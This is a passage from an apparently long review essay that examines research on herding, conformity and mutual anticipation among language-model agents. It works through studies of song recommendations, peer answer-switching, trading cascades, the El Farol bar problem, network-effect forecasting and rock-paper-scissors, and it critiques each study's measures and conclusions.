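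The comparison with people is rough. Music Lab's participants listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics and recommended songs. The participants could also sample as many songs as they liked. Each population of agents used a single model, and the personas may not have made the agents as varied as a human crowd. Hashemi and colleagues say a matched experiment with people is needed to rule out these differences as the explanation.

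People preferred songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, and most of the models did not. This difference probably makes people look more suggestible than they are, because some of their herding under strong influence may have come from the order of the list rather than the counts.

A more basic limit is that no agent earned anything by choosing well, so there was no best response. The divergence of 1.19 therefore doesn't measure how much the agents lost by following the counts, or whether they lost anything. An agent that has seen only the titles has little else to go on, and a song that others recommended may well be worth reading.

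But the counts are a poor guide to quality, because they depend on how many agents read each song. If 50 agents read one song and 20 recommend it, while five read another and all five recommend it, the first song has the higher count even though a smaller share of its readers recommended it. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead of four, the average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75.

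### Changing an answer after seeing someone else's

Questions with right answers can show whether following others leads to mistakes. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave each option. They then showed it an answer they had chosen, presented as a peer's, and checked whether the model changed its own.

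The model switched answers 48% of the time when the peer gave the model's second choice and 29% of the time when the peer gave the option the model had rated least likely. Switching was most common when the model had low confidence in its own answer and had given the peer's answer a relatively high probability. Cho and colleagues describe that probability as the model's perception of the peer's confidence, but it measures the model's own confidence in the peer's answer. It is reasonable for a peer's answer to change a close decision, but on factual questions, seeing the second choice lowered the model's accuracy.

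Whether the model switched answers also depended on how the prompt presented its peers. When the prompt gave the number or percentage of peers behind each answer, the model mostly switched only if more peers disagreed with it than agreed. When the prompt listed the peers' answers one at a time, the model tended to switch unless at least three peers agreed with it. It also switched more often when the disagreeing peers came first, which is a mistake because the order carries no information about the answer.

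Peers' reasons persuaded agents the most. When agents saw these reasons on factual questions, they switched 30% of the time, compared with 21% or 22% in the other formats, and the number of peers on each side affected them least.

Cho and colleagues also had groups of five agents answer a question, see each other's answers, and revise their own. A group succeeded only if all five agreed on the right answer. 29% of groups succeeded when the researchers used features that encouraged switching, including reasons for the answers, compared with 16% when they used features that discouraged it. The groups that switched more agreed less often, but they were right about 54% of the time when they did agree, compared with 23% for the others. The agents seem to have learned something from the reasons, so calling all of this switching herding would be misleading.

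### Does herding survive a conversation?

In most of Cho and colleagues' experiments, the peers were only lines in a prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026, first released in September 2025), an audit of 576 language-model simulations, argues that this isn't interaction. The audit reran the experiment as a round-table discussion, in which the agent had to work out the others' opinions from what they said. Herding fell substantially, and in some configurations it disappeared.

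Overall, the experiment's design changed the odds of switching by a factor of 1.54. If agents switched 48% of the time under the original design, the rate in the discussion would be about 37%. That reduction is real, but too small to justify dismissing the whole effect as an artifact.

The audit's other objection is that models recognise famous experiments and may give the results they think are expected. Six recent models could identify the purpose of about 84% of the conformity studies from their instructions. But identifying an experiment when asked doesn't prove that recognising it changed a model's behaviour in it.

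It is also unclear whether interaction itself made the difference. In a discussion, the agent sees arguments as well as opinions, and it isn't shown how many others are on each side. In a different experiment, on friendships and enmities, the auditors changed one feature at a time and found that adding interaction alone had a negligible effect. Giving the agents varied profiles and disguising the purpose of the experiment had much larger effects.

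How much the objection matters depends on the research question. The audit mainly addresses claims that agents behave like people, who rarely receive a neat summary of what everyone thinks. But a software agent may well read one, for example on a website that displays likes or downloads. For that agent, a count in the prompt accurately represents what it would see.

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it, and their decisions produced cascades. The researchers could predict these cascades, including whether they would spread through the network, from a single agent's responses, but only if they had measured how it responded to both the number of accounts it followed and the number of those that had shared the post. Responses to a static prompt can therefore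 predict what happens when agents interact, provided the prompt contains everything the agents respond to.

The song experiment also avoids part of the audit's objection, because earlier agents made every recommendation in its counts. But its agents never talked to each other, and some models may have recognised Music Lab.

Conversation doesn't reliably prevent herding. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Han and colleagues in which seven agents assessed misinformation. When more of the agents could communicate with each other, they agreed faster but were more likely to be confidently wrong together.

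*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that when large models assessed applications one after another, they agreed with each other more than 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of errors. The paper attributes this to cascades, which it defines as cases where earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the evidence does. But similar models reading the same application would often agree, and make the same errors, even without seeing each other's decisions. To tell copying from shared judgment, researchers need to know what each agent would have decided alone, information that the independent world provided in the song experiment.

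### Wrong answers from Group Blue

The clearest evidence that models conform without a reason comes from *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026). It gave 12 open models questions with a single correct answer and showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time.

That figure alone doesn't show a mistake in reasoning. Seven people who agree are usually right, and only the experimenters knew that these seven were wrong.

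Soffer and colleagues then told each model that it belonged to Group Blue and labelled the peers as members of Group Blue or Group Green. Conformity rose to 16.4% when the peers were in the model's own group and fell to 4.2% when they were in the other one. The labels were arbitrary and unrelated to who was likely to be right, so a model choosing answers only for accuracy would have treated both groups alike. People show the same bias more strongly. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, 58% conformed to their own group and 8% to the other.

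Soffer and colleagues found that adding a peer who gave the correct answer can increase conformity to a wrong majority, although it should make that majority less convincing. When the majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter from the other, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%, averaged over three ways of forming the groups. Reasoning step by step halved conformity to unlabelled peers, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and removed most of the effect of the group labels.

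### When the crowd moves the price

In a market, other traders' choices are informative, but following them can be expensive because their purchases raise the price. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tested four models in a trading game where an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader has a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees what earlier traders did. Unlike the song experiment, this game has payoffs, so we can calculate the best response.

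Suppose the first two traders buy, and the third has a bad signal. If the first two were following their signals, there is an 84% chance that the asset is worth 100. The bad signal lowers that chance to 70%, so the third trader should value the asset at 70.

If the price has stayed at 50, the third trader should follow the crowd and buy, for an expected profit of 20. With the same history and signal, the trader should sell if the price has risen to 84 to reflect the earlier purchases. An agent that ignores the earlier trades will value the asset at 30 and sell at either price. Selling at 50 gives it an expected loss of 20, leaving it 40 worse off than if it had bought.

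The models mostly ignored the earlier trades. With the price fixed at 50, they followed their own signals more than 99% of the time, although herding would have been the better choice in about a third of their decisions. When the price moved too slowly to reflect all the information in the trades, they never herded and followed their signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for human finance professionals. They earned an average of 3.8 lire, the game's currency. The models earned 15 lire after Hansen and Lee told them in the prompt when herding was optimal.

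When the price fully reflected earlier trades, following one's own signal was always right, and the models did so 61% of the time, compared with 46% for the professionals. But ignoring the earlier trades led to a different mistake. After two purchases, a trader with a good signal should value the asset at 93 and buy at the price of 84, but an agent that considers only its signal values the asset at 70 and sells. In about 9% of decisions, the models made the same trade whatever their signal was. When the earlier trades leaned one way in those cases, the models always traded the other way.

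When the price was fixed or slow-moving, many of the models' decisions to follow their private signal were not best responses, although Hansen and Lee call such decisions "rational". In nearly two thirds of their written explanations, the models calculated the asset's value from their own signal alone. Hansen and Lee also suggest that AI traders could mean fewer price bubbles, which may be true.

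Oddly, models used their colleagues' opinions well in the medical experiment but ignored other traders here. One explanation is that the medical prompt stated how reliable each colleague was, whereas a trader has to infer what the others knew from what they did. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes this inference as a basic human ability that AI agents may not have been trained to imitate. The trading game's design may also have contributed, because each model had to state what it would do after a good signal and after a bad one, which encourages two different answers. However, the professionals had to do the same.

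## What happens when all the agents anticipate each other in the same way?

Agents can all make the same choice without copying anyone. If they run the same model and read the same history, they may all make the same forecast and act on it at the same time.

### A bar with room for sixty

In the El Farol bar problem, a forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong because everyone acts on it. In the original version, from Arthur's *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), 100 people decide whether to go to the bar, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 of them go.

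Suppose attendance over the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. Someone who expects a repeat of last week forecasts 35 and goes. Someone who expects the mirror image of last week's figure around 50 forecasts 65 and stays at home, and so does someone who sees a five-week cycle and forecasts 76.

Now suppose all 100 people use the same rule to forecast attendance. If the forecast is below 60, everyone goes and the bar is packed. If it is 60 or more, nobody goes and the bar is empty. The shared forecast is therefore on the wrong side of 60 every week, however clever the rule is. If the rule is "the same as last week", attendance alternates between 100 and 0. If everyone notices this and switches to "the same as two weeks ago", they are still wrong. After a week of 100 followed by a week of 0, they all expect 100 and stay at home, so the bar is empty again.

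Arthur's simulated agents avoided this because each had its own set of forecasting rules, drawn at random from a large pool. Each agent acted on whichever of its rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating, but it averaged 60. If most of the rules in use forecast a crowd for a while, few agents went, so the rules that had forecast low attendance became more accurate and more agents started using them.

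Arthur asked what would happen if all the agents had the same set of rules, but left the question to readers. The agents would score the rules on the same record and pick the same one, so attendance would again be either 100 or 0. Copies of one language model are probably closer to this case than to Arthur's varied agents, although randomness in their replies keeps them from being identical.

### Correlation without imitation

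This matters even if the agents don't think exactly alike. Suppose each of the 100 agents goes to the bar with probability 0.9 after a quiet week and 0.3 after a crowded one, and each makes its own random draw. About 90 go after a quiet week, about 30 the week after that, and then about 90 again. Average attendance is 60, but attendance in any given week is far from that. The agents are all trying to avoid the crowd and none is copying another, but their choices are correlated because the same history changes all their probabilities at once.

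Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for how much this widens the swings. If N agents each go with average probability p, and any two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ, then:

Variance of attendance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

With 100 independent agents and p = 0.6, the variance is 24 and the standard deviation is about 5 agents. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation to 16. In the example above, the correlation is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 30. For the eighteen drivers with full transcripts, traffic swung between two routes with a standard deviation of around 7, so the formula gives a correlation of about 0.6.

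Physicists have studied the same effect in the minority game, a simplified El Farol in which an odd number of agents choose between two sides and those on the less popular side win. In the simulations that Moro reviews, each agent remembers which side won the last m rounds and has two strategies, each a table that gives a move for every possible sequence of m winners. If m is 2, only 16 such tables exist, so 101 agents must share many of them, and the number on each side swings much more than if everyone tossed a coin. If m is 6, there are so many possible tables that agents rarely share one, and the swings are smaller than with coin tosses. Agents that learn from past rounds can therefore do better than chance, but only if their strategies differ enough.

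Losses also occurred without imitation in a language-model version of El Farol. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, play for 20 rounds. An agent scored 10 points for going to the bar if at most six agents went and −2 otherwise, and 1 point for staying home. Every agent learned the previous round's attendance, and in some games agents could also see some or all of the others' choices. The group scored 192 points on average when agents saw only attendance, and 125 when every agent saw every other agent's choices, with later rounds counting slightly less. In the games where agents could see some of the others, they tended to move away from what those others had just done rather than copy them.

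The drop is large, but the fully informed agents still earned about as much as they would have in the symmetric mixed equilibrium, where every agent goes with the same probability and that probability makes going and staying home equally good. Their lower earnings therefore aren't a sign of irrational play. Ten agents in that equilibrium would have earned 128, the same as if they had stayed home every round. The other agents did better than that, and sending exactly six agents every round would have earned 821. Ilami and Heydari tuned the game until attendance swung back and forth, so their result shows that such losses can happen but not how common they are.

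### Did language models overload the bar?

Mori and Johnson make the stronger claim that language-model agents in this kind of game "often perform worse than if they were flipping coins". They ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and room for one or two. The agents knew the number of players and the capacity, saw attendance for the previous five to ten rounds, and couldn't communicate.

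The main comparison had four agents and a bar with a capacity of two, so the bar was overloaded when three or four agents went. Larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%.

Mori and Johnson compare these figures with agents that each go to the bar at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, so average attendance equals capacity. These random agents overload the bar in 25.9% of rounds with three agents and room for one, and in 31.25% with four agents and room for two.

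That is a sensible target for someone running a power grid, who wants to avoid overload, but the agents' prompt told them to maximise their payoff, even though it also called overload a "bad outcome". An agent earns 1 if it goes to the bar and the bar isn't overloaded, or if it stays at home and the bar is overloaded. Otherwise it loses 1.

Under this rule, an agent that follows the baseline gets a lower payoff than it could. Suppose there are three agents and room for one, and the other two each go with probability 1/3. Going wins if neither of them goes, which happens 44% of the time, while staying home wins only if both go, which happens 11% of the time. The agent should therefore go every round. The other two have the same reason to go, until so many agents go that going no longer wins more often than staying home.

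### The equilibrium under this payoff rule

We can find where that process balances. Let p be the probability that each agent goes. With three agents and room for one:

Chance that going wins = (1 − p)²

Chance that staying wins = p²

These are equal when p is 1/2. The bar overflows when two or three agents go, so at that probability it overflows in 3/8 + 1/8 = 50% of rounds. Mori and Johnson get the same 50% in an appendix, where they ask which shared probability produces the most winners. They keep the lower baseline because their concern is safety.

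With four agents and room for two, going wins if at most one of the other three goes, and staying wins if all three go:

Chance that going wins = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)²

Chance that staying wins = p³

Setting these equal gives p³ − 3p² + 1 = 0, so p is about 0.65. The chance that three or four agents go is 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, or about 57%.

| | 3 agents, room for 1 | 4 agents, room for 2 |
|---|---|---|
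| Baseline: chance of going | 33% | 50% |
| Baseline: rounds overloaded | 25.9% | 31.25% |
| Equilibrium: chance of going | 50% | 65% |
| Equilibrium: rounds overloaded | 50% | 57% |

The gap comes entirely from the reward for staying at home. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) restates the usual El Farol payoffs, in which staying at home earns nothing whether or not the bar is crowded. If agents gain as much from a good evening at the bar as they lose from a crowded one, then with four agents and room for two, each goes half the time in equilibrium and the bar overflows in 31.25% of rounds. Mori and Johnson's baseline would have been the right comparison for that game.

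There are other equilibria too. If the same two of the four agents always go, nobody can gain by switching, and the bar is never overloaded. If the same three always go, the bar is overloaded in every round, but still nobody can gain by switching. A goer who stayed at home would still lose, because the bar would then have only two agents and wouldn't be overloaded. Agents that always best-respond could therefore produce almost any overload rate, so we can't tell from the rate alone whether they reasoned badly.

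Winnings would be more informative than overload rates, the only measure Mori and Johnson use to compare larger and smaller models. Two agents win in each round of the first arrangement, one in each round of the second, and about 1.1 on average in the mixed equilibrium. Four agents tossing coins would average 1.25, so in a sense they do better as a group than in the mixed equilibrium, but each could do better still by going more often.

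### What remains of the claim

The smaller models' 53.8% is slightly below the equilibrium rate, so it isn't evidence that they played badly. The larger models' 72.5% is well above it. Four independent agents would produce that rate if each went about 74% of the time. An agent facing three such opponents would win about 17% of the time by going and about 41% by staying at home. If the larger models behaved this way, they would have won more by going less often, so that part of the claim holds.

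However, the 72.5% is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. At least three of the four agents must have gone in each overloaded round, so a 72.5% rate means the average agent was at an overloaded bar in at least 54% of all rounds. But when Mori and Johnson sorted their agents into three groups by behaviour, 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent runs with larger models fell into a group whose members were at an overloaded bar in only 20.6% of rounds on average.

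The comparison between model sizes also has problems. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the number of agents, the capacity, the model size, the agents' personalities and the method of adding randomness all varied between runs, and they give no confidence intervals. The personalities alone could account for the 19-point gap between larger and smaller models. Each agent's prompt included a short personality description, such as "You are cautious and prefer avoiding crowds." In games with three larger-model agents and room for one, the bar overflowed in 25% of rounds when all three were cautious, 70% when they were contrarian, 81% when they followed trends, and 89% when they were optimists.

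Mori and Johnson's measurements suggest that the optimists overloaded the bar because each of them went nearly every time. They attribute the overload to agents with similar reasoning synchronising, but their measure of independence doesn't support this. They calculated an effective number of independent agents, which is 3 if three agents' choices are uncorrelated and 1 if they always move together. It was between 2.88 and 2.98 for the four groups with a shared personality, compared with 2.80 for three agents tossing coins.

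Similar reasoning could still explain this. If three agents conclude every week that they should go, they agree perfectly, but their choices never vary, so no correlation can be calculated. However, agents can share an inclination to go without reading the history in the same way. A prompt that tells every agent to expect an uncrowded bar is enough to produce it.

In a follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) used seven agents built on very small models such as GPT-2, which forecast attendance from a string of past counts. When there was room for fewer than about half of the agents, the simplest population had the least overload. With more room, varied models that adapted did best. The paper describes the simplest population as identical language models, but its methods section defines it as independent coin tosses, so this is another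 comparison with a coin. The program also made some agents act *against* their model's forecast. If three such agents all go because their models forecast a crowd, they overload a bar with room for one or two.

### Twenty agents that could talk

None of these agents could arrange who would go. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) let 20 GPT-4o agents send short messages to others nearby as they moved around a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable when 12 or more agents were inside. In ten runs of 1,000 steps, the number inside climbed to that threshold and then settled slightly above it.

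The agents' messages probably didn't cause this stability. An agent in the bar could notice the crowding and leave while others stayed, and no agent could move more than one square per step, so a sudden rush was impossible. Similar inertia helped the forty commuters settle down. If anything, the messages drew agents in. They gathered in groups before they entered, and some invited others to join them. However, one agent left the crowded bar and announced that it was making space.

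Takata and colleagues also report that agents outside the bar stayed where they were 81% of the time when it was crowded and 39% when it wasn't, which the researchers interpret as sensible waiting. But only agents inside were told whether the bar was crowded, and those outside could talk only to others outside. A simpler explanation is that the bar was crowded mainly in the later part of each run, when the agents still outside were the ones least inclined to go in. The agents also had no goal, no payoffs and no attendance figures, so the experiment can't show whether they forecast each other well.

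### When thinking alike helps

In other games, agents benefit from thinking alike. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other player was running the same model, then had them play single rounds without history or messages. Thinking alike mostly helped when the players gained by matching, but several small open models came close to the worst possible result when the players gained by choosing differently.

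Two larger models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in both kinds of game. Two copies with the same information can't reliably choose different actions, so these models probably relied on a difference between the copies, such as one being Player 1 and the other Player 2.

Forecasts also behave differently when people gain from each other's participation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, illustrate this with six scholars deciding whether to attend a conference. Scholar 1 values the trip itself at 1, scholar 2 at 2, and so on up to 6. Attending costs 4.4, and each scholar gains 0.5 for every other scholar who comes:

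Payoff = own value + 0.5 × number of others attending − 4.4

If each scholar at first expects to be alone, only scholars 5 and 6 would go. With those two there, scholar 4 would get 4 + 1 − 4.4 = 0.6, so scholar 4 joins. Scholar 3, with three others there, would get 0.1 and joins too. Scholar 2 would get −0.4 even with four others there and stays away, so the process stops at four scholars.

Now suppose everyone expects full attendance. Everyone except scholar 1 would go. Scholar 2 would then find only four others there, lose 0.4, and drop out, which again leaves four. When everyone forecasts an attendance of four, four attend, which economists call a fulfilled-expectation equilibrium.

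At El Farol, raising the shared forecast from 59 to 61 cuts attendance from 100 to 0. Here, raising the forecast by two adds only about one person, so each further step of reasoning brings the scholars closer to the right answer. In the traffic game, each step reversed the answer.

### Fifty forecasts of how many will join

Liu and colleagues gave a larger version of this game to 50 GPT-5 agents, whose own values ran from 0 to 49. The gain from each participant, called the network strength, was either 0.25 or 0.75. The researchers chose six prices at which the equilibrium number of participants was 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0, and asked every agent how many agents it expected to join.

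Without any history, the agents expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones. Their root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 6.7 participants with the weak network effect and 14.0 with the strong one.

We would expect this pattern from any forecast pulled towards the middle. At the lowest price the right answer is 50 and forecasts can't go higher, so every error is an underestimate. At the highest price the right answer is 0, so every error is an overestimate. We can learn much only from the four prices in between. An agent that ignored the price and always answered 25 would show the same pattern, with a typical error of 17.1.

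The larger error under the strong network effect doesn't need a new explanation either. In equilibrium, the number of participants is (50 − price) ÷ (1 − network strength). At a price of 40, that is about 13 with the weak effect and 40 with the strong one. Participation falls from 50 to 0 as the price rises by 37.5 points in the weak case and by 12.5 in the strong case, so an agent that reacts too mildly to price will be further off in the strong case. Reasoning to the equilibrium also takes more steps in the strong case, because each step multiplies the remaining error by the network strength. An agent that starts 25 participants off needs three steps to get within one participant in the weak case and twelve in the strong case.

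The agents may also have lacked the information to do better. The paper says each agent knew its own value, the price, the network strength and the payoff formula, but doesn't mention whether agents were told how the others' values were distributed. Without that information, nobody could calculate the equilibrium, and it would be reasonable to guess a number near the middle or to use one's own value as a clue to everyone else's. The agents seem to have used their own values this way, since those with higher values expected more participants.

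### What history added

A pull towards the middle is harder to use as an explanation for the results when agents can see earlier rounds. Liu and colleagues had the agents play six rounds at changing prices and varied how many earlier rounds they could see. The table gives the typical error, measured in participants.

| Order of prices | Weak effect, one past round | Weak effect, longest history | Strong effect, one past round | Strong effect, longest history |
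|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising steadily | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Falling steadily | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Swinging, then narrowing | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Swinging ever wider | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

A long, steady history cut the error to well under half of what it was with no history. When the price swings grew wider, a long history reduced the error by about a third. When they narrowed, even the longest history left the error about the same as with none. Only the narrowing case supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion that irregular histories gave little help.

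Agents forecast less accurately with a short, irregular history than with no history. With the strong network effect, their error was 18.7, larger than if they had answered 25 every time, so something must have pulled their forecasts away from the middle.

The errors most likely came from the agents' reliance on the previous round's count. In the steady sequences, the equilibrium number changes by 10 each round, so an agent that repeated the last number would be off by about 10. In the narrowing sequence, it runs 0, 50, 10, 40, 20, 30, and the same agent would have a typical error of 33. The agents' errors after one irregular round were about half that, as if they had given the last count some weight but not all of it. The counts they saw came from the agents' actual decisions, so they may have differed somewhat from the equilibrium numbers. When prices fell steadily and participation should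 have risen, the forecasts also stayed too low even with a long history, as would happen if they lagged behind the trend.

These errors change fewer decisions than their size suggests. If each participant adds 0.25 points to the payoff, an agent that is wrong by 6.7 participants misjudges its payoff by about 1.7 points. That changes the decision only for agents whose payoff from joining is close to zero, about two of the fifty. With the strong network effect, an error of 14 participants shifts the estimated payoff by 10.5 points and could change the decisions of about ten agents. In the El Farol problem, by contrast, a shared forecast that is wrong by two people can lead all hundred to make the wrong choice.

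## Do stronger models anticipate others better?

The evidence so far is mixed. More capable models herded less in the song experiment, but larger models overloaded the bar more often. One of the older models that Riemer and colleagues tested scored little better than chance against an opponent that always played Rock. Newer models do far better, at least when the opponent follows a pattern.

### Three hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors

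*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people who had played rock-paper-scissors in an earlier experiment. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 120B. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 bots, and each model played every bot 20 times. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

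Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule in 90% of rounds. The simplest goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and another copies the player's last move. Two harder ones choose their next move based on whether they just won, lost or tied, and the hardest also takes into account how it changed its move the round before. The other eight bots adapt by looking for patterns in the player's moves and playing whatever beats the move they expect.

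A player who chooses at random wins a third of the time, and one who knew a fixed bot's rule would win about 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues don't list exact win rates, but their charts show that GPT 5.1 and the two Gemini models won more often than people did, though less than 90% of the time. These models did especially well against the two bots that react to the last result, while people and GPT OSS won about as often as chance against those bots. Neither people nor any of the models did much better than chance against the hardest fixed bot.

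All the players won less often against the adaptive bots. Against the two hardest, people and GPT OSS won less than a third of the time, so these bots were exploiting them. The other three models won slightly more than a third of the time.

The three stronger models also learned faster than people, who eventually won about as often. GPT OSS won less often as the game went on, perhaps because it couldn't make good use of a long history.

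The models had one big advantage over people because every prompt listed all the earlier rounds, whereas people saw each result once and had to remember it. People might have found the patterns sooner with a written record. But they knew that the bot's strategy was fixed, and the models' prompt didn't include that information.

### Programs that imitate the players

To find out how the players differed, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Each program reads the game so far and gives a probability to each of the player's next moves. The search started from a program that gives every move a probability of one third, and it favored programs that were simple and that accurately predicted games they had not been fitted to. For each kind of player, they then picked the simplest program that predicted almost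 as well as the best one.

All the chosen programs learn which moves have worked well and count the opponent's moves to predict the next one. They differ in what they count and in whether they learn from moves the player didn't make.

| Player | What the program counts | Learns from moves not made |
|---|---|---|
| People | Each of the opponent's moves | No |
| GPT OSS 120B | Each of the opponent's moves | Yes |
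| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Each move, given the opponent's previous move | Yes |
| GPT 5.1 | Each move, given the opponent's previous two moves | Yes |

The bot that cycles through the moves plays each one a third of the time, so it looks random if you count only how often it plays each move. Counting what it plays after rock shows that it nearly always plays paper next.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models win more because they model the opponent in more detail. That can't be the whole explanation, because none of these counts include the player's own moves, and the two bots that react to the last result can't be predicted reliably without those moves. However, the programs for people, for Gemini and for GPT 5.1 also learn how well each move does after every combination of the two players' last moves, which is enough to beat both bots without predicting what they will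 do.

The last column of the table may matter more. Suppose the player chooses rock and the bot chooses paper. The program for people learns only that rock did badly. The models' programs also infer that paper would have tied and scissors would have won. This counterfactual reasoning lets them learn about three moves in each round instead of one, which could explain why the stronger models learned faster and people later caught up. The GPT OSS program does this too, but it keeps a single value for each move regardless of the previous round, so it can't learn patterns that depend on that round.

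These findings describe programs that imitate the players' choices, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the players think this way. The programs also leave a lot unexplained. For example, the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash typically gave the model's actual move a probability of about 0.49, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

### Opponents that anticipate the player

All of these programs reason at level 1, because they forecast the opponent without considering that the opponent may be forecasting them. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, reached a different conclusion about GPT-5. Their version of rock-paper-scissors used the letters J, Q and Z, and the opponents were algorithms that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2, with 40 rounds at each level.

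GPT-5 outscored people against all three opponents. Its score rose by about 0.06 points a round with each extra level of reasoning by the opponent, while people's fell by 0.03 and that of DeepSeek's chat model fell by 0.23. Sohail and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 reasoned one level deeper than each opponent, which is the right level. The scores are stronger evidence than these estimates, because the analysis left out the 45% of rounds in which no level stood out, and agents that more often reasoned at the right level didn't score reliably higher.

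GPT-5 had no such lead in the second game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that tracked the employee's choices and considered what the employee would expect it to do. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points a round and people averaged about 27, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek earned about 18 points, mainly because they shirked more than 95% of the time.

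These gaps cannot be attributed to model size alone, because GPT-5 reasons at length before answering, while the other models were not told to reason in the standard version of the test. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) varied size and reasoning effort separately in a game between a hider and a seeker. Payoffs did not rise steadily with either one against an opponent that models how the other player learns.

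### From a belief to a best response

To play well against a bot, a model must predict the bot's move and choose a good reply. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) separated three steps: forming a belief, evaluating what each action would earn, and choosing an action. They tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in games played only once.

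The researchers told each model how many steps its opponent would think ahead and checked whether the model chose a best response. Most models did so even when the opponent thought fairly far ahead, and reasoning models did so more reliably. Many of the errors in one game were arithmetic. The paper calls this behaviour "belief-coherent", but the researchers had supplied the belief. In the matrix games, the models had to infer their beliefs from a history, and the open models had to answer with a single letter. Given these differences, the finding that frontier models act correctly on a given belief doesn't contradict the finding that open models make poor use of the information in their hidden states.

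When Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli let the models choose how many levels to reason, most stopped at level 3 or 4, though they were capable of more. Stopping early can be sensible. In their guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds and level-0 players average 50, level 1 picks 33, level 2 picks 22, and higher levels approach the equilibrium of 0. But if everyone else picks 33, a player who picks 22 beats one who picks 0.

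The models also adjusted their play to the opponent they were told they faced. Against humans, o3 usually stopped at level 2, but against a language model, an expert or itself, it went straight to the equilibrium. All eight models went straight to the equilibrium when told they were playing themselves.

### Does the action match the stated depth?

An agent's action often doesn't reveal how deeply it reasoned. In the two-road game, for example, level-1 and level-3 drivers both pick the upper road. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore introduces four games in which agents at different levels, up to at least level 9, pick different actions.

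In one of them, each of two players asks for 50 to 70 points and receives them. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets 24 extra, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets 8 extra. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on down to 50. Another model read the player's written reasoning to find what it expected its opponent to do. This gave a stated depth, which Zhang and Sarkar compared with the depth implied by the player's action.

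The players were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. When the prompt described the opponent's level, the depth the models stated and the depth they acted on were almost identical at all ten levels tested. Zhang and Sarkar plot this agreement as curves and give no overall percentage. They call the agreement an upper estimate because they could compare only the replies in which both depths were clear.

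Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the correct action in only 41% to 54% of trials, depending on the game, compared with 71% to 93% for the other three models. At the deeper levels, its individual steps were correct, but it usually took one too few.

That small slip can greatly lower a player's score. Against an opponent who asks for 60, asking for 58 earns 82 points, while asking for 60 earns 60, less than the 70 a player would have earned by ignoring the opponent and asking for 70. Sonnet may have been at a disadvantage, though, because Zhang and Sarkar turned on reasoning mode for Qwen and Gemma but left Sonnet and DeepSeek on their providers' default settings.

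### Thirty past moves instead of a description

In a second test, the models could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves but got no description of its level. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that accuracy in this test fell "sharply and unevenly across games". The table gives the range across the four models.

| Game | Correct when told the level | Correct when shown past moves | Levels at which the scored answer is the best response to such moves |
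|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for 50 to 70 points | 49–91% | 81–91% | 8 of 10 |
| Auction | 54–93% | 10–18% | 1 of 10 |
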